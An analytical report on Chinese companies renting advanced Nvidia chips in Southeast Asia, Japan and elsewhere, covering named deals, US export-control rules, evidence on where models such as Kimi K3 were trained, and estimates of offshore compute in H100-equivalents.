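INF Tech, which develops AI for finance and health, rents much less compute, but reporters have traced more of the companies involved. According to the Wall Street Journal investigation described in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*, Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, which built them into servers and sold 32 racks of 72 chips each (2,304 in total) to Indosat for about $100 million. Indosat had installed them in Jakarta by October 2025.

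Aivres reportedly found the customer before Indosat committed to the purchase. INF signed the contract, but representatives of Fudan University in Shanghai took part in the negotiations. INF's founder, Qi Yuan, also heads the university's AI institute. Fudan researchers may therefore use some of the chips, but these links do not prove it. A lease identifies the company that pays for the compute, but that company may share it with others.

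The seller, Aivres, also has Chinese connections. PC Gamer reports that Inspur, a Chinese company on the US trade blacklist, owns a third of Aivres's parent company. It also says the chips "made their way to China", although they stayed in Indonesia.

INF told the Wall Street Journal that it does no research with military applications and complies with US export controls. Indosat's chief executive, Vikram Sinha, said American and Chinese customers go through the same regulatory process.

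### Facilities that Chinese companies run themselves

Chinese technology companies also operate data centers abroad. Asia Times reports that they can buy computing power from a provider in Southeast Asia or install their own server cabinets there. Grey's *Tencent Cloud launches Osaka Cloud Region and third data center in Japan* describes Tencent's own expansion in Japan, where it also reportedly rents from Datasection. Sinolytics' *Malaysia emerges as AI hotspot* lists ByteDance's plans to invest about $2.13 billion in a Malaysian AI hub and another $350 million in data centers in Johor.

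These announcements give little information about advanced AI chips. The 2023 license requirement covered Chinese companies' foreign sites, so any recent Nvidia chips there should be licensed, belong to another company, or fall below the rule's limits. The sites may also hold chips from before the rule, Chinese-made chips or ordinary cloud servers. Investment figures include land, buildings and power equipment as well as computers, and companies do not always carry out their plans.

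Chinese-owned servers abroad can also have non-Chinese users. Tencent Cloud, for example, can rent its servers in Osaka to Japanese businesses. Counting by ownership would attribute that compute to China, although counting by use would attribute it to Japan. An ownership count would therefore overstate China's use of compute, the opposite of the error in the Oracle case.

### Rental inside the United States

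Chinese companies could also rent chips in the United States, but much less information is available about this. In 2025, SemiAnalysis believed that ByteDance had a few sizable deals there, notably in Northern Virginia, but gave no chip count. Some of that capacity may have served TikTok's American users. ByteDance has since had to sell its US business, according to Asia Tech Review's *DayOne*, so the 2025 estimate is a poor guide to what it uses there now.

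A sale of chips from one American company to another for use in the United States is not an export, and Tan notes that the same is true when the buyer is a US subsidiary of a foreign company. BIS therefore had little power over the purchase or the later rental. Tan thinks Chinese companies probably rent inside the United States too but prefer other countries, where the US government is less able to collect intelligence on them.

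These rentals would count as Chinese compute only in an estimate based on who uses the chips, because the chips have American owners and are in the United States. Researchers who looked for Chinese offshore compute only in Asia would miss them.

### Why the owner's headquarters mattered

US export rules applied to the delivery of chips and depended on where the chips were going and who would receive them. Until November 2026, a company from outside China could typically import Nvidia's best chips into Malaysia without a US license, according to Tom's Hardware. The company also needed no license to then rent the chips to a Chinese firm.

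Export rules treated the chips for the planned Malaysian cluster differently depending on who owned them. If ByteDance had bought the 36,000 chips itself, the supplier would have needed a license, and BIS would have presumed that it should refuse. Aolani, however, could buy the same chips for the same building and rent all of them to ByteDance. The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia* reports that Aolani stressed that its customers do not own the chips or have any claim over them. An Nvidia spokesperson said the rules deliberately allowed cloud companies to build and run data centers "outside controlled countries."

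Another reason the deals stayed within the rules is that ByteDance, INF, Indosat and Fudan were not on the Entity List, the main US trade blacklist. OECD's *Tencent Circumvents US Export Controls to Access Nvidia Blackwell AI Chips* (2025), an incident entry on the Japanese deal, concludes that the deal did not violate the rules then in force. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which was never enforced, would have made such deals harder in some countries. Companies in Malaysia or Singapore would have needed US authorization to import advanced chips, while Japan was among 18 allies that could have continued to import them freely.

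The test also covered a company's ultimate parent, so a Chinese company did not count as foreign just because it had a holding company in the Cayman Islands. Such a holding company can still make the ultimate parent harder for outsiders to identify. Datasection has to publish accounts because it is listed in Tokyo. Aolani has no such listing, and there is less public evidence about who owns it.

DayOne shows how a business with Chinese origins can separate from its parent. The Chinese data center company GDS set up its international arm in Singapore in 2022 and renamed it DayOne in January 2025. New investors reduced GDS's stake to 19.4 percent, slightly less than the stakes held by the American investment firm Coatue and by entities related to Hillhouse, an Asian investment firm. Asia Tech Review calls this a simple template that other Chinese companies could copy by spinning out their foreign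 assets, diluting the parent's stake and bringing in new investors and directors. DayOne leases space rather than chips, so its nationality mattered less under the chip rules than Aolani's did. It mattered more to American customers and investors, and to DayOne's plans for a US listing.

Chinese companies expected Washington to close the route. Shortly before the November rule, three people told reporters that a major Chinese cloud provider was discussing whether to lock in Nvidia capacity abroad, according to The Business Times' *China AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity amid spy scandal* (2026). Smaller AI developers were considering approaching rental companies in Southeast Asia. These discussions and inquiries do not show how much additional capacity anyone obtained.

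### How the host regions compare

Malaysia has the largest reported clusters with Chinese users, but reports of Chinese demand extend well beyond it. The November rule requires a US license to export advanced chips to five of the countries in this comparison, according to *US moves to block China's remote access to AI chips* (2026).

| Host | Reported use by Chinese companies | Newly named in the November 2026 rule |
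|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | ByteDance through Oracle and Aolani | Yes |
| Singapore | Mainly a base for providers and lenders | Yes |
| Indonesia | INF Tech; ByteDance considered a further cluster | Yes |
| Thailand | ByteDance space at DayOne | Yes |
| Japan | Tencent through Datasection; Tencent Cloud's own sites | No |
| Gulf states | No case comparable to the four above | No |
| Brazil | No case comparable to the four above | Yes |

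Construction is cheaper in the Malaysian state of Johor than in neighboring Singapore. Fortune (2025) reported that, at its current pace, the state could overtake Northern Virginia as the world's largest data center corridor within five years. Nikkei Asia's *Malaysia's data center boom* describes ByteDance, Tencent and GDS operating in the same area as Microsoft and Oracle. After smuggling cases, Malaysia introduced its own permit requirement for advanced US chips in 2025, but data center operators continued renting to Chinese customers.

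Singapore's role is mainly commercial. Aolani and DayOne have their headquarters there, as does Megaspeed, the cloud provider with the unaccounted-for chips. The Singaporean bank DBS was arranging Aolani's loan. Asia Times reports that about a fifth of Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2026 came from Singapore, but buyers can install the chips elsewhere, so this share does not measure Singapore's computing capacity.

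Indonesia and Thailand have fewer documented cases. Those in Indonesia include INF's rental in Jakarta and a cluster of more than 7,000 B200s that ByteDance reportedly considered. In Thailand, ByteDance has booked space from DayOne, and Datasection plans a cluster of 5,000 B200s in Bangkok. Datasection has not named a user for that cluster, so its reported relationship with Tencent is not enough to count the chips as part of China's compute.

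Japan differs from these countries because it is a close US ally and the November rule does not name it. Datasection's Australian project also gives the company capacity in another allied country. Chinese companies therefore do not depend entirely on Southeast Asia for access to foreign chips, although the Japanese deal is much smaller than the reported arrangements in Malaysia.

Suspicion that Chinese firms use compute in the Gulf is stronger than the evidence for it. American concern has focused on G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates that had business ties with Huawei, but those past ties do not show that a Chinese developer rents chips there. Datasection has discussed a data center of 150 to 180 megawatts with a Dubai company, and its list of possible projects includes 70,000 B300s in the Emirates. It has no contract for the project and has not named a customer.

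The US also imposed controls on the Gulf earlier, requiring licenses to export advanced chips to the Emirates and Saudi Arabia when Malaysia was still generally exempt. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips if they met strict security and reporting requirements. These requirements give Washington a way to ask about users that it lacked in the Malaysian deals, but they do not establish who is using the chips.

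The evidence for Brazil concerns plans. SemiAnalysis expected ByteDance to expand quickly in Latin America but did not identify a Brazilian cluster. BIS nevertheless placed Brazil alongside the four Southeast Asian countries as a destination with an "unacceptable risk of diversion." That is a judgment about where chips might go or who might use them, so it should not add capacity to China's total without evidence of a deployment.

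## Is offshore capacity used to train leading models?

Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their leading models in Southeast Asia, while DeepSeek reportedly trains in China. The evidence conflicts most for Kimi K3, which the Beijing startup Moonshot AI released in July 2026. Moonshot, its cloud provider and the US government disagree about which chips were used to train the model, and nobody has established where the chips were.

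A Malaysian cluster reserved for training is directly relevant to how good a rival's next model could be, but a cluster of the same size that answers questions from customers in Jakarta is poor evidence. A developer that has copied a trained model home can also keep using it if the cloud company ends the contract, but would lose the rented capacity for serving users.

A company could switch a large cluster from inference to training when it is ready to start a new model. Serving foreign users from Malaysia also frees chips in China for other work. Inference capacity abroad can therefore help a rival's program indirectly, but counting all of it as training capacity would exaggerate that help.

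### How a remote training run works

The developer first moves its training data to storage in the foreign data center. Suppose it has 100 terabytes of text and code and a connection that carries 10 gigabits per second:

100 terabytes × 8 bits per byte ÷ 10 gigabits per second = 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours

A video collection 50 times as large would take 46 days over the same connection. Flying that much data there on hard drives can be quicker.

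In 2025, four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur with hard drives full of training data, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Asia Times summarizes. They rented about 300 Nvidia servers at a Malaysian data center to process the data. The trip did not appear to break any law. If each server had eight chips, a common design, they had about 2,400 chips. That is enough for serious work, but Moonshot reportedly had access to a cluster about eight times as large. Asia Times does not identify the company or the model, so the case is better evidence that remote training is practical than that anyone has trained a leading model this way.

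Once the data is in place, engineers install their software and start the job, either on site or over a network from China. Each chip works on a small part of the data. The chips then combine their results and adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. A large run repeats this many thousands of times over weeks or months. The software regularly saves a copy of the weights to storage in the same data center, so that a broken chip does not ruin the run.

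Finally, the developer sends the finished weights to China. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which would take up 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each. The same connection could carry them in about 75 minutes. The developer can then run the model on chips in China or publish the weights for anyone to download.

A model's weights do not normally contain a record of the data center where the model was trained. Researchers therefore have to find out from people who know about the training or from documents such as leases.

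### The evidence by model

| Model and developer | Reported training location | Reported chips | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, Alibaba | Southeast Asia | Advanced Nvidia chips | Unnamed people |
| Doubao, ByteDance | Southeast Asia | Advanced Nvidia chips | Unnamed people |
| DeepSeek's models | China | Nvidia chips bought before the US limits; possibly newer ones | Unnamed people; a US official on the newer chips |
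| LongCat 2.0, Meituan | Not stated | Chinese-made chips | Meituan |
| Kimi K3, Moonshot | Unclear | Nvidia chips supplied by Alibaba; possibly newer ones in Thailand | Unnamed people; a US official on Thailand |

The evidence on Qwen and Doubao comes from a Financial Times report of November 2025, which The Irish Times republished as *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips*. Two people with direct knowledge said that Alibaba and ByteDance were among the companies training their latest language models in data centers across Southeast Asia. They said offshore training had increased steadily since April 2025, when the United States restricted sales of the H20 to China. A data center operator in Singapore called the region "an obvious choice" for companies that needed the best chips. Alibaba and ByteDance did not respond to the newspaper's requests for comment.

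This account fits the leases that reporters and analysts have traced, but the two people did not say which versions of Qwen or Doubao they meant, how many chips the companies used, or whether every stage of training took place abroad. An estimate could reasonably count some of Alibaba's and ByteDance's offshore capacity as training capacity, but the report does not support any particular share.

DeepSeek was the exception in the same report. People familiar with the company said it trained in China, on a sizable cluster of Nvidia chips it had built up before the US limits took effect. It was also working closely with Huawei, which had stationed a team of engineers at DeepSeek's Hangzhou headquarters. DeepSeek has since planned a 1-gigawatt data center in Inner Mongolia, part of which could open in late 2027 or early 2028, according to Asia Tech Review's *Alibaba, Moonshot and the US government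 squabble over what trained Kimi K3*.

Chiacu of Reuters noted in July 2026 that a senior Trump administration official had said in February that DeepSeek trained its latest model on Nvidia's most advanced chip, possibly in violation of US export controls. Renting such chips abroad was legal at the time, so a violation would more likely involve smuggled chips or an unlicensed purchase than an ordinary lease. Smuggled chips in China would fit the report that DeepSeek trains its models there, but not the claim that it relies on older hardware.

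Meituan, a Chinese company best known for food delivery, said it trained LongCat 2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters (weights), entirely on Chinese-made chips rather than Nvidia's (Fortune, 2026). So a strong Chinese model is not by itself evidence that its developer rented chips abroad.

### What trained Kimi K3?

Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on July 17, 2026, and said its performance approached that of Fable, Anthropic's leading public model. Five days later Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with Nvidia's Blackwell-generation GB300 chips and using them in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models." This statement presents training only as the likely purpose and does not mention K3.

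Kratsios separately alleged that Moonshot had used outputs from Fable to train K3, a technique called distillation. Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, notes that Kratsios presented no evidence for this. The allegation is relevant to how K3 became so capable, but not to where the chips were.

Moonshot did not immediately respond to the accusations. A spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington called Kratsios's comments "entirely unfounded," according to TVB News' *Chinese embassy refutes US claim Moonshot steals from Anthropic model*.

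It is also unclear whether the alleged arrangement in Thailand was a purchase, a rental or both. Ferreira (2026) writes in *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* that the US government says Moonshot bought Blackwell systems and also rented time on foreign clouds. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that Kratsios accused the company of obtaining the hardware illegally and accessing it through an unnamed party in Thailand. The difference matters because only a purchase would have required a US license.

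Bloomberg offered a different explanation for K3 at the end of July. It reported that Moonshot had an agreement with Alibaba, one of its largest investors, to use a cluster of about 20,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, the generation before Blackwell. According to The Next Web, Bloomberg reported that Moonshot trained K3 on this cluster. Rooprai of Reuters summarizes the report more cautiously, saying that the cluster provided a key portion of the computing power behind the Kimi models. Reuters could not confirm the report.

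Several people told Bloomberg that the chips were H200s. Alibaba called that claim "completely groundless" but did not deny supplying chips, and Asia Tech Review writes that the company confirmed renting some Nvidia capacity to Moonshot. A cluster of 20,000 H200s, or of H800s from the same Hopper generation, would be roughly 20,000 H100-equivalents. The same number of H20s, also Hopper chips, would be only about 3,000, which would make the cluster a much less likely place to train a model as large as K3.

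The type of chip would also be a clue to the location. Alibaba's data centers in China could still have H800s or H20s that it bought legally. The location of H200s would be harder to infer, because the United States did not begin to consider licenses for them until January 2026. They could be in China, with or without a license, or in another country. The Next Web reports that the cluster's location is unclear and that Chinese cloud companies have sometimes rented restricted chips abroad and leased them to customers in China. In that case, Moonshot's contract would be with a Chinese company, but the compute would be offshore.

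Asia Tech Review apparently places the Alibaba cluster in Thailand. The Next Web and Reuters treat the cluster as separate from Moonshot's access to Blackwell chips through Southeast Asia. Their reading is more plausible because the Alibaba chips are reportedly from an older generation than those in Kratsios's accusation. A person familiar with Moonshot confirmed that the company had a way to access Blackwell chips through the region but did not say whether it rented or bought them. This supports part of the US account but does not establish that Moonshot used the chips for K3.

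In November, Bloomberg reported that financing documents show Moonshot renting 32 servers with Blackwell chips in Qingyang, in western China. Moonshot disputes the documents and says it has no business relationship with the servers' owner (Stan, 2026, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*). Even if the documents are accurate, the deal dates from August, after K3's release, so Moonshot could not have used those servers to train K3.

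As of early December 2026, there is good reason to think that Moonshot used Nvidia chips for K3 and had some access to newer ones abroad, but K3 is not a confirmed example of offshore training. Moonshot's next model may be a clearer case, since the company was looking for more Blackwell chips to train it, according to The Information's *Chinese AI Startup Moonshot Seeks More Nvidia Blackwell Chips for Next Model*.

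### Does distance rule out large-scale training?

ChinaTalk argues that Chinese companies probably cannot use their offshore compute for large-scale training because of latency, the delay in sending data between machines. If this were right, an estimate of China's training capacity could leave out rented clusters in Southeast Asia. A reader replied that the delay between China and a foreign data center should not prevent training. The reader is right about a training run inside one cluster, but ChinaTalk's argument is more plausible for a run that combines several clusters.

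Chips in a training run have to communicate constantly. TechSpot says that training a leading model typically takes a dense cluster with fast connections, so that thousands of chips can keep their copies of the model synchronized. A chip does no useful work while it waits for data from another, so even a very short delay wastes a lot of computing time if it occurs at every step.

Light travels through optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometers per second. Beijing is roughly 4,500 kilometers from Johor, so a signal needs at least this long for the round trip:

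9,000 km ÷ 200,000 km per second = 0.045 seconds

For two chips 200 meters apart in the same data center, the equivalent figure is:

0.4 km ÷ 200,000 km per second = 0.000002 seconds

Real delays are longer, because cables do not run in straight lines and network equipment adds time. A signal takes more than 20,000 times as long to travel between the cities as it does inside the data center, so splitting a tightly synchronized job evenly between chips in Beijing and Johor would be very inefficient.

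A company that rents a whole cluster in Johor does not have this problem, because all the chips, the training data and the saved copies of the model are in the same place. The engineers in Beijing send occasional commands and receive reports on the run's progress. A delay of a tenth of a second in starting a two-month run makes no practical difference. American developers also run jobs in data centers far from their offices.

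Combining sites is much harder, and the limited capacity of long-distance connections is as much of an obstacle as the delay. Suppose two sites were training a model with 2.8 trillion parameters and had to exchange a two-byte adjustment for each parameter. Sending those 5.6 terabytes over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection would take about seven and a half minutes, which is too long to repeat after every step of a run with thousands of steps. Developers can reduce the problem by compressing the data or synchronizing less often, but using one large cluster is far simpler.

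An estimate of offshore training capacity should therefore include the size of the largest individual clusters as well as the total. Ten clusters of 2,000 chips in different countries could run a lot of inference and many small experiments, but they are a poor substitute for one cluster of 20,000. ByteDance's largest reported projects in Malaysia are big enough to matter for training leading models. The 36,000 B200s that Aolani plans to install for ByteDance would have about four and a half times the arithmetic speed of 20,000 H200s. INF Tech's 2,304 chips in Jakarta would be more suitable for smaller models.

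Distance is not a serious barrier to inference either. A user in Beijing would hardly notice an extra tenth of a second before a chatbot hosted in Johor started to answer. The larger difficulty is that the user's questions might contain information the company cannot send abroad.

### What limits training abroad

The reader who disputed ChinaTalk's argument thought that Chinese restrictions on exporting user data were probably a bigger barrier than latency. Industry insiders told the Financial Times that Chinese technology companies are not allowed to move private data out of the country, so if a Chinese client wants a model customized with its own data, that training has to happen in China. Carrying the data abroad on hard drives would not avoid this restriction.

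These restrictions affect some stages of training more than others. A developer first trains a general model on a huge collection of material, much of which can come from public websites, books and code. It may then adapt the model with a smaller set of more sensitive data, such as customers' conversations or a bank's records. The developer could do the first stage in Malaysia, then copy the weights to China and do the second there. Because adapting a model usually takes far less computation than the initial training, most of the computation could still happen abroad even under a strict ban on exporting private data.

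Asia Times reports that Beijing's pressure on companies to use domestic chips has led many to look for Nvidia chips abroad. In the short term, a policy meant to reduce China's dependence on American chips may therefore be sending more training to Malaysia. It could later reduce offshore training if Chinese chips become good enough to train leading models routinely, as Meituan's LongCat 2.0 suggests they might.

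For now, companies often divide the work between Nvidia and domestic chips. The Financial Times found that most Chinese developers preferred Nvidia's for training but were increasingly using domestic ones for inference. TechSpot attributes the preference to Nvidia's performance and mature software, which save engineers work when they train very large models. A company that follows this pattern would reserve its best foreign clusters for training and serve Chinese users from data centers in China. Training would then make up a larger share of its offshore compute than of its total compute.

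Demand from foreign customers is a reason to think that less offshore capacity is used to train leading models. Alibaba and ByteDance use data centers in Southeast Asia to serve users outside China as they try to win a larger share of the global cloud market, and Chinese companies are also expanding their access to data centers in the Middle East. ByteDance also needs a lot of computing to choose what its video and shopping apps show each user. These recommendation systems run all day, and ByteDance cannot pause them for two months to train a new language model on the same chips. If data on Chinese users has to stay in China, the recommendation capacity abroad presumably serves people in other countries. Even when ByteDance trains models on that capacity, some of them will be for recommending videos, so training there is weak evidence about the next version of Doubao.

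Moonshot also needs chips to serve its users. By July 20, three days after it unveiled K3, it had stopped accepting new subscriptions because demand exceeded its compute, according to Shen (2026), *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*. By November it was reportedly seeking remote access to Nvidia chips in Europe (Hess, 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*). It mainly wanted capacity for inference but also asked about training clusters, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*.

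## How much compute do Chinese firms rent abroad?

Published estimates mostly fall between 670,000 and about 1 million H100-equivalents for 2026. If the higher figure is right, more than a third of the AI compute available to Chinese companies is in other countries. These estimates combine press reports, chip sales and guesses about unreported deals, and they depend heavily on the size of one ByteDance cluster in Malaysia.

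### ChinaTalk's count

ChinaTalk's April 2026 estimate is the most detailed. It includes both the chips in China and the chips abroad that Chinese companies use remotely.

| Source of the compute | Median, H100-equivalents | Range | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled into China | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | 16% |
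| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | 32% |
| Used remotely abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | 36% |
| Total | 2,842,000 | 1.8–4.8 million | 100% |

The remote line is the largest. Its share of the total, and what it adds to the 1,816,000 H100-equivalents inside China, are:

1,026,000 ÷ 2,842,000 = 36 percent of the total

1,026,000 ÷ 1,816,000 = 56 percent on top of the chips in China

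Legal purchases have the narrowest range because the sellers are public companies that report their sales. H20s make up nearly half of this line. The domestic line represents about 2.4 million chips, most of them much slower than an H100. Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C account for about 700,000 of the line's 904,000 H100-equivalents. The remote line could represent far fewer chips, about 410,000 if they were all B200s.

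ChinaTalk estimated remote compute with a Monte Carlo simulation. In this method, the researcher gives each uncertain quantity a range of plausible values. A computer picks a value for each at random, adds them up, and repeats this many thousands of times. The median is the middle result, and the spread of results gives the range.

The biggest variable in this simulation is ByteDance's cluster with Oracle in Johor. ChinaTalk also entered ranges for Tencent's and Alibaba's projects in Southeast Asia, and for Chinese use of data centers in the United States, Europe and the rest of Asia, which it based on tender documents and other reports. INF Tech's rental in Jakarta has a narrow range because the number of chips is known. A multiplier then raises the total to allow for undiscovered deals. The line covers somewhat more than rentals because Chinese companies built some of the clusters for themselves.

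The simulation's result depends on the ranges chosen for its inputs. ChinaTalk used the same method to estimate how many chips were smuggled into China in 2025, and its median rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents after news of one alleged plot by executives of the server maker Supermicro to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China. A similar discovery about a rented cluster could change the estimate of compute rented abroad just as much.

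ChinaTalk gives a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million H100-equivalents for the total. The four low ends in the table add up to 1.75 million and the four high ends to 4.8 million, so ChinaTalk seems to have added them. That makes the range too wide if the errors are independent, because all four lines are unlikely to be near their low ends at once. Treating the errors as independent would give very roughly 2.2 to 4 million. Even so, with the other lines at their medians, the remote line's range of 600,000 to 1.8 million would put the share of China's compute that is abroad anywhere from 25 to 50 percent.

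### How much the share depends on smuggling

The share also depends on the estimate of smuggled chips, and other researchers' estimates are higher than ChinaTalk's. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled through 2025, which it says is about a third of China's total compute. That implies a total of about 2 million, close to the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk counts inside China.

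In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) write that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. Based on Epoch AI's figures for power per chip, this would be about 1 million H100s, or 720,000 B200s with the computing power of 1.8 million H100s. These numbers would be lower if the 1.5 gigawatts includes cooling and other building systems. The 1.5-gigawatt figure may also cover chips smuggled in 2026, which ChinaTalk's April estimate could not.

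| Estimate of smuggled chips, H100-equivalents | Total for China with ChinaTalk's other lines | Remote share of total | Remote compute as an addition to chips in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk: 452,000 | 2.8 million | 36% | 56% |
| Epoch AI: 660,000 | 3.1 million | 34% | 51% |
| Nanos and colleagues, if all H100s: 1.0 million | 3.4 million | 30% | 43% |
| Nanos and colleagues, if all B200s: 1.8 million | 4.2 million | 24% | 32% |

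Even with the highest smuggling figure, remote compute is about a quarter of the total. But the two categories can overlap, because an estimator could count a server smuggled out of a Malaysian data center as both smuggled and remote compute.

### King's bounds

King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, starts with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI data. She subtracts sales to China and to companies that don't provide cloud services, which leaves about 16 million. Subtracting what the leading American AI developers use at cloud companies leaves about 11 million. After she sorts through the smaller buyers, about 9 million remain that someone could rent.

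Nine million is therefore a very loose upper bound on what Chinese companies rent, because they could only reach it if every other commercial customer rented nothing. King herself calls the figure outsized compared with what journalists have reported.

Her lower bound of 670,000 comes from reported deals, and she thinks the true figure is probably close to it if the reports are accurate. Chinese companies would need only about 7 percent of the 9 million to reach 670,000, and about 11 percent to reach ChinaTalk's median. Unreported deals would push the true figure up, but it could fall below her lower bound if some of the reported capacity is planned and not yet running.

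King also writes that even a modest share of American cloud compute could be increasing China's AI compute by over 60 percent. She says that ChinaTalk's figure, which she rounds to 1 million, would increase it by at least 80 percent. ChinaTalk's own numbers give 56 percent. The difference comes from what each compares the rentals with. If King's first percentage refers to her lower bound, the two percentages imply that China's own compute is at most:

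670,000 ÷ 0.60 = about 1.1 million

1,000,000 ÷ 0.80 = 1.25 million

King probably leaves smuggled chips out of this base. Epoch AI traced nearly 300,000 smuggled H100-equivalents in indictments and investigative reporting, and calls this about a quarter of the compute that China acquired legally or made itself. That puts the legal and domestic total at about 1.2 million, in line with King's percentages. ChinaTalk's 1.8 million includes 452,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, and the remainder is slightly higher than the total implied by Epoch AI's figures. The larger percentages are therefore rented compute as a share of the chips China acquired legally or made itself, while the 56 percent is a share of all the chips in China.

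For an individual company, renting can matter more than these national averages suggest. King notes that the United States reportedly limits each Chinese customer to buying 75,000 H200s, or 75,000 H100-equivalents. Rentals had no such limit when she wrote in May 2026. One cluster that Aolani planned for ByteDance would have provided 90,000 H100-equivalents.

### Estimates from the autumn of 2026

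The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, forecasts that China will have remote access to 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to ServerNews's *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). The IFP forecasts that China's total compute will grow from 4.6 million to 8.8 million H100-equivalents, so the remote share would rise from 22 percent to 32 percent. The 2.8 million figure covers only remote access, although ChinaTalk gives the same number for all of China's compute.

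The IFP and ChinaTalk estimates of remote access for 2026 are nearly identical, but IFP's estimate of the remaining compute, 3.6 million H100-equivalents, is twice ChinaTalk's. Some of this difference must be due to timing, since the IFP estimate came out six months later and Chinese companies kept making and buying chips. The estimates may also differ in their figures for smuggling or Huawei's output. The forecast for 2027 was published in October, before the new US rule on remote access, so the expected near-tripling may not happen.

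Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) estimates that the compute installed in the United States will be 6 times what is available to Chinese firms in 2027. If the United States closed off remote access, stopped smuggling and withdrew its licenses for H200 sales, the ratio would rise to 12. Assuming the American total stayed the same, this means that remote access, new smuggling and H200 purchases would together supply about half of the compute Chinese firms could otherwise use in 2027. The headline figures do not separate the three, so remote access alone could supply much less than half, which would be consistent with the IFP forecast of 32 percent.

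SemiAnalysis measures leased data center space instead of chips. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) expect the capacity that the largest Chinese technology companies lease overseas to double between 2026 and 2029 to nearly 4 gigawatts, which implies about 2 gigawatts in 2026. They estimate that all data centers in China have a combined capacity of over 24 gigawatts.

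Two gigawatts could hold very different amounts of AI compute. Epoch AI's estimates for individual sites range from about 190 H100-equivalents per megawatt at Alibaba's Zhangbei data center to about 1,230 at DayOne's Nusajaya campus:

2,000 MW × 190 = 380,000 H100-equivalents

2,000 MW × 1,230 = about 2.5 million H100-equivalents

The high figure is unrealistic for space that Chinese companies fill with their own servers, because the US requires a license for advanced chips. Much of the space may hold ordinary servers. But the 2 gigawatts excludes what Everlyn and colleagues describe as hundreds of thousands of chips that Chinese companies rent from Western clouds. Renting 300,000 chips would provide 300,000 H100-equivalents if all are H100s, or 750,000 if all are B200s. This range is broadly consistent with the other estimates but doesn't independently support them, because Everlyn and colleagues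 refer readers to SemiAnalysis's earlier work on Oracle, which is also the best-known source on the cluster that matters most in ChinaTalk's simulation.

Epoch AI's sales data is the starting point for several of these estimates, but its own count by user includes no Chinese companies.

### The ByteDance–Oracle cluster

SemiAnalysis's forecast of 600 to 700 megawatts for this cluster converts as follows, taking the midpoint and assuming that the figure includes cooling and that the chips are B200s:

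650 MW ÷ 1.25 = 520 MW for computing equipment

520 MW ÷ 2.08 kW per chip = 250,000 chips

250,000 × 2.5 = 625,000 H100-equivalents

This one cluster would equal 61 percent of ChinaTalk's median for all remote access. If the forecast was for 700 megawatts of computing equipment alone, the cluster would have about 840,000 H100-equivalents, or 82 percent of the median. With 600 megawatts in total and the higher overhead factor of 1.4 that Epoch AI uses for most operators, it would have about 515,000, or half the median.

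Nvidia's Blackwell chips can process 4-bit numbers faster than 8-bit numbers, so rating them at 4-bit speed could make the cluster look larger than ChinaTalk's entire estimate. In a separate analysis, IFP estimated that without chip exports or smuggling to China, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much of the AI compute produced in 2026 as China, depending on whether Blackwell chips are rated at 8-bit or 4-bit speed. Applying that 2.3-fold difference to the ByteDance cluster would raise it from 625,000 H100-equivalents to nearly 1.5 million. But that figure would not be comparable with ChinaTalk's median, which uses 8-bit speeds. The cluster would nearly match the median if each of its 250,000 chips counted as about four H100s, but at 8-bit speeds each counts as about two and a half.

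The cluster may be much smaller than the forecast, since Oracle appears to lease only about 100 megawatts from DayOne. If all of that power went to B200 servers rented to ByteDance, the cluster would have about 48,000 chips, or 120,000 H100-equivalents. It could be larger, because Oracle may lease more space in Johor from other developers. The public evidence doesn't show where the cluster falls between 120,000 and 625,000 H100-equivalents, a difference equal to about half of ChinaTalk's median.

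### Planned and running capacity

The other named deals are much smaller. The newest is with the British neocloud Nscale, which has about $3 billion in leasing deals with Chinese customers, including ByteDance and Tencent, according to a Financial Times report summarized in AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026). Under these deals Tencent is to use 6,000 GB300 chips in Indonesia. Adding up the deals with a reported number of chips or megawatts, and counting each Blackwell chip as 2.5 H100s, gives:

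| Deal | H100-equivalents | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance and Oracle, Malaysia | 625,000 | Forecast for mid-2026; running capacity unknown |
| ByteDance and Aolani, Malaysia | 90,000 | Planned; lenders paused a related loan in November 2026 |
| Tencent and Datasection, Japan and Australia | Up to 37,500 | Partly running when reported in December 2025 |
| Tencent and Nscale, Indonesia | 15,000 | Planned |
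| INF Tech and Indosat, Indonesia | 5,800 | Installed by October 2025 |
| Total | About 770,000 | |

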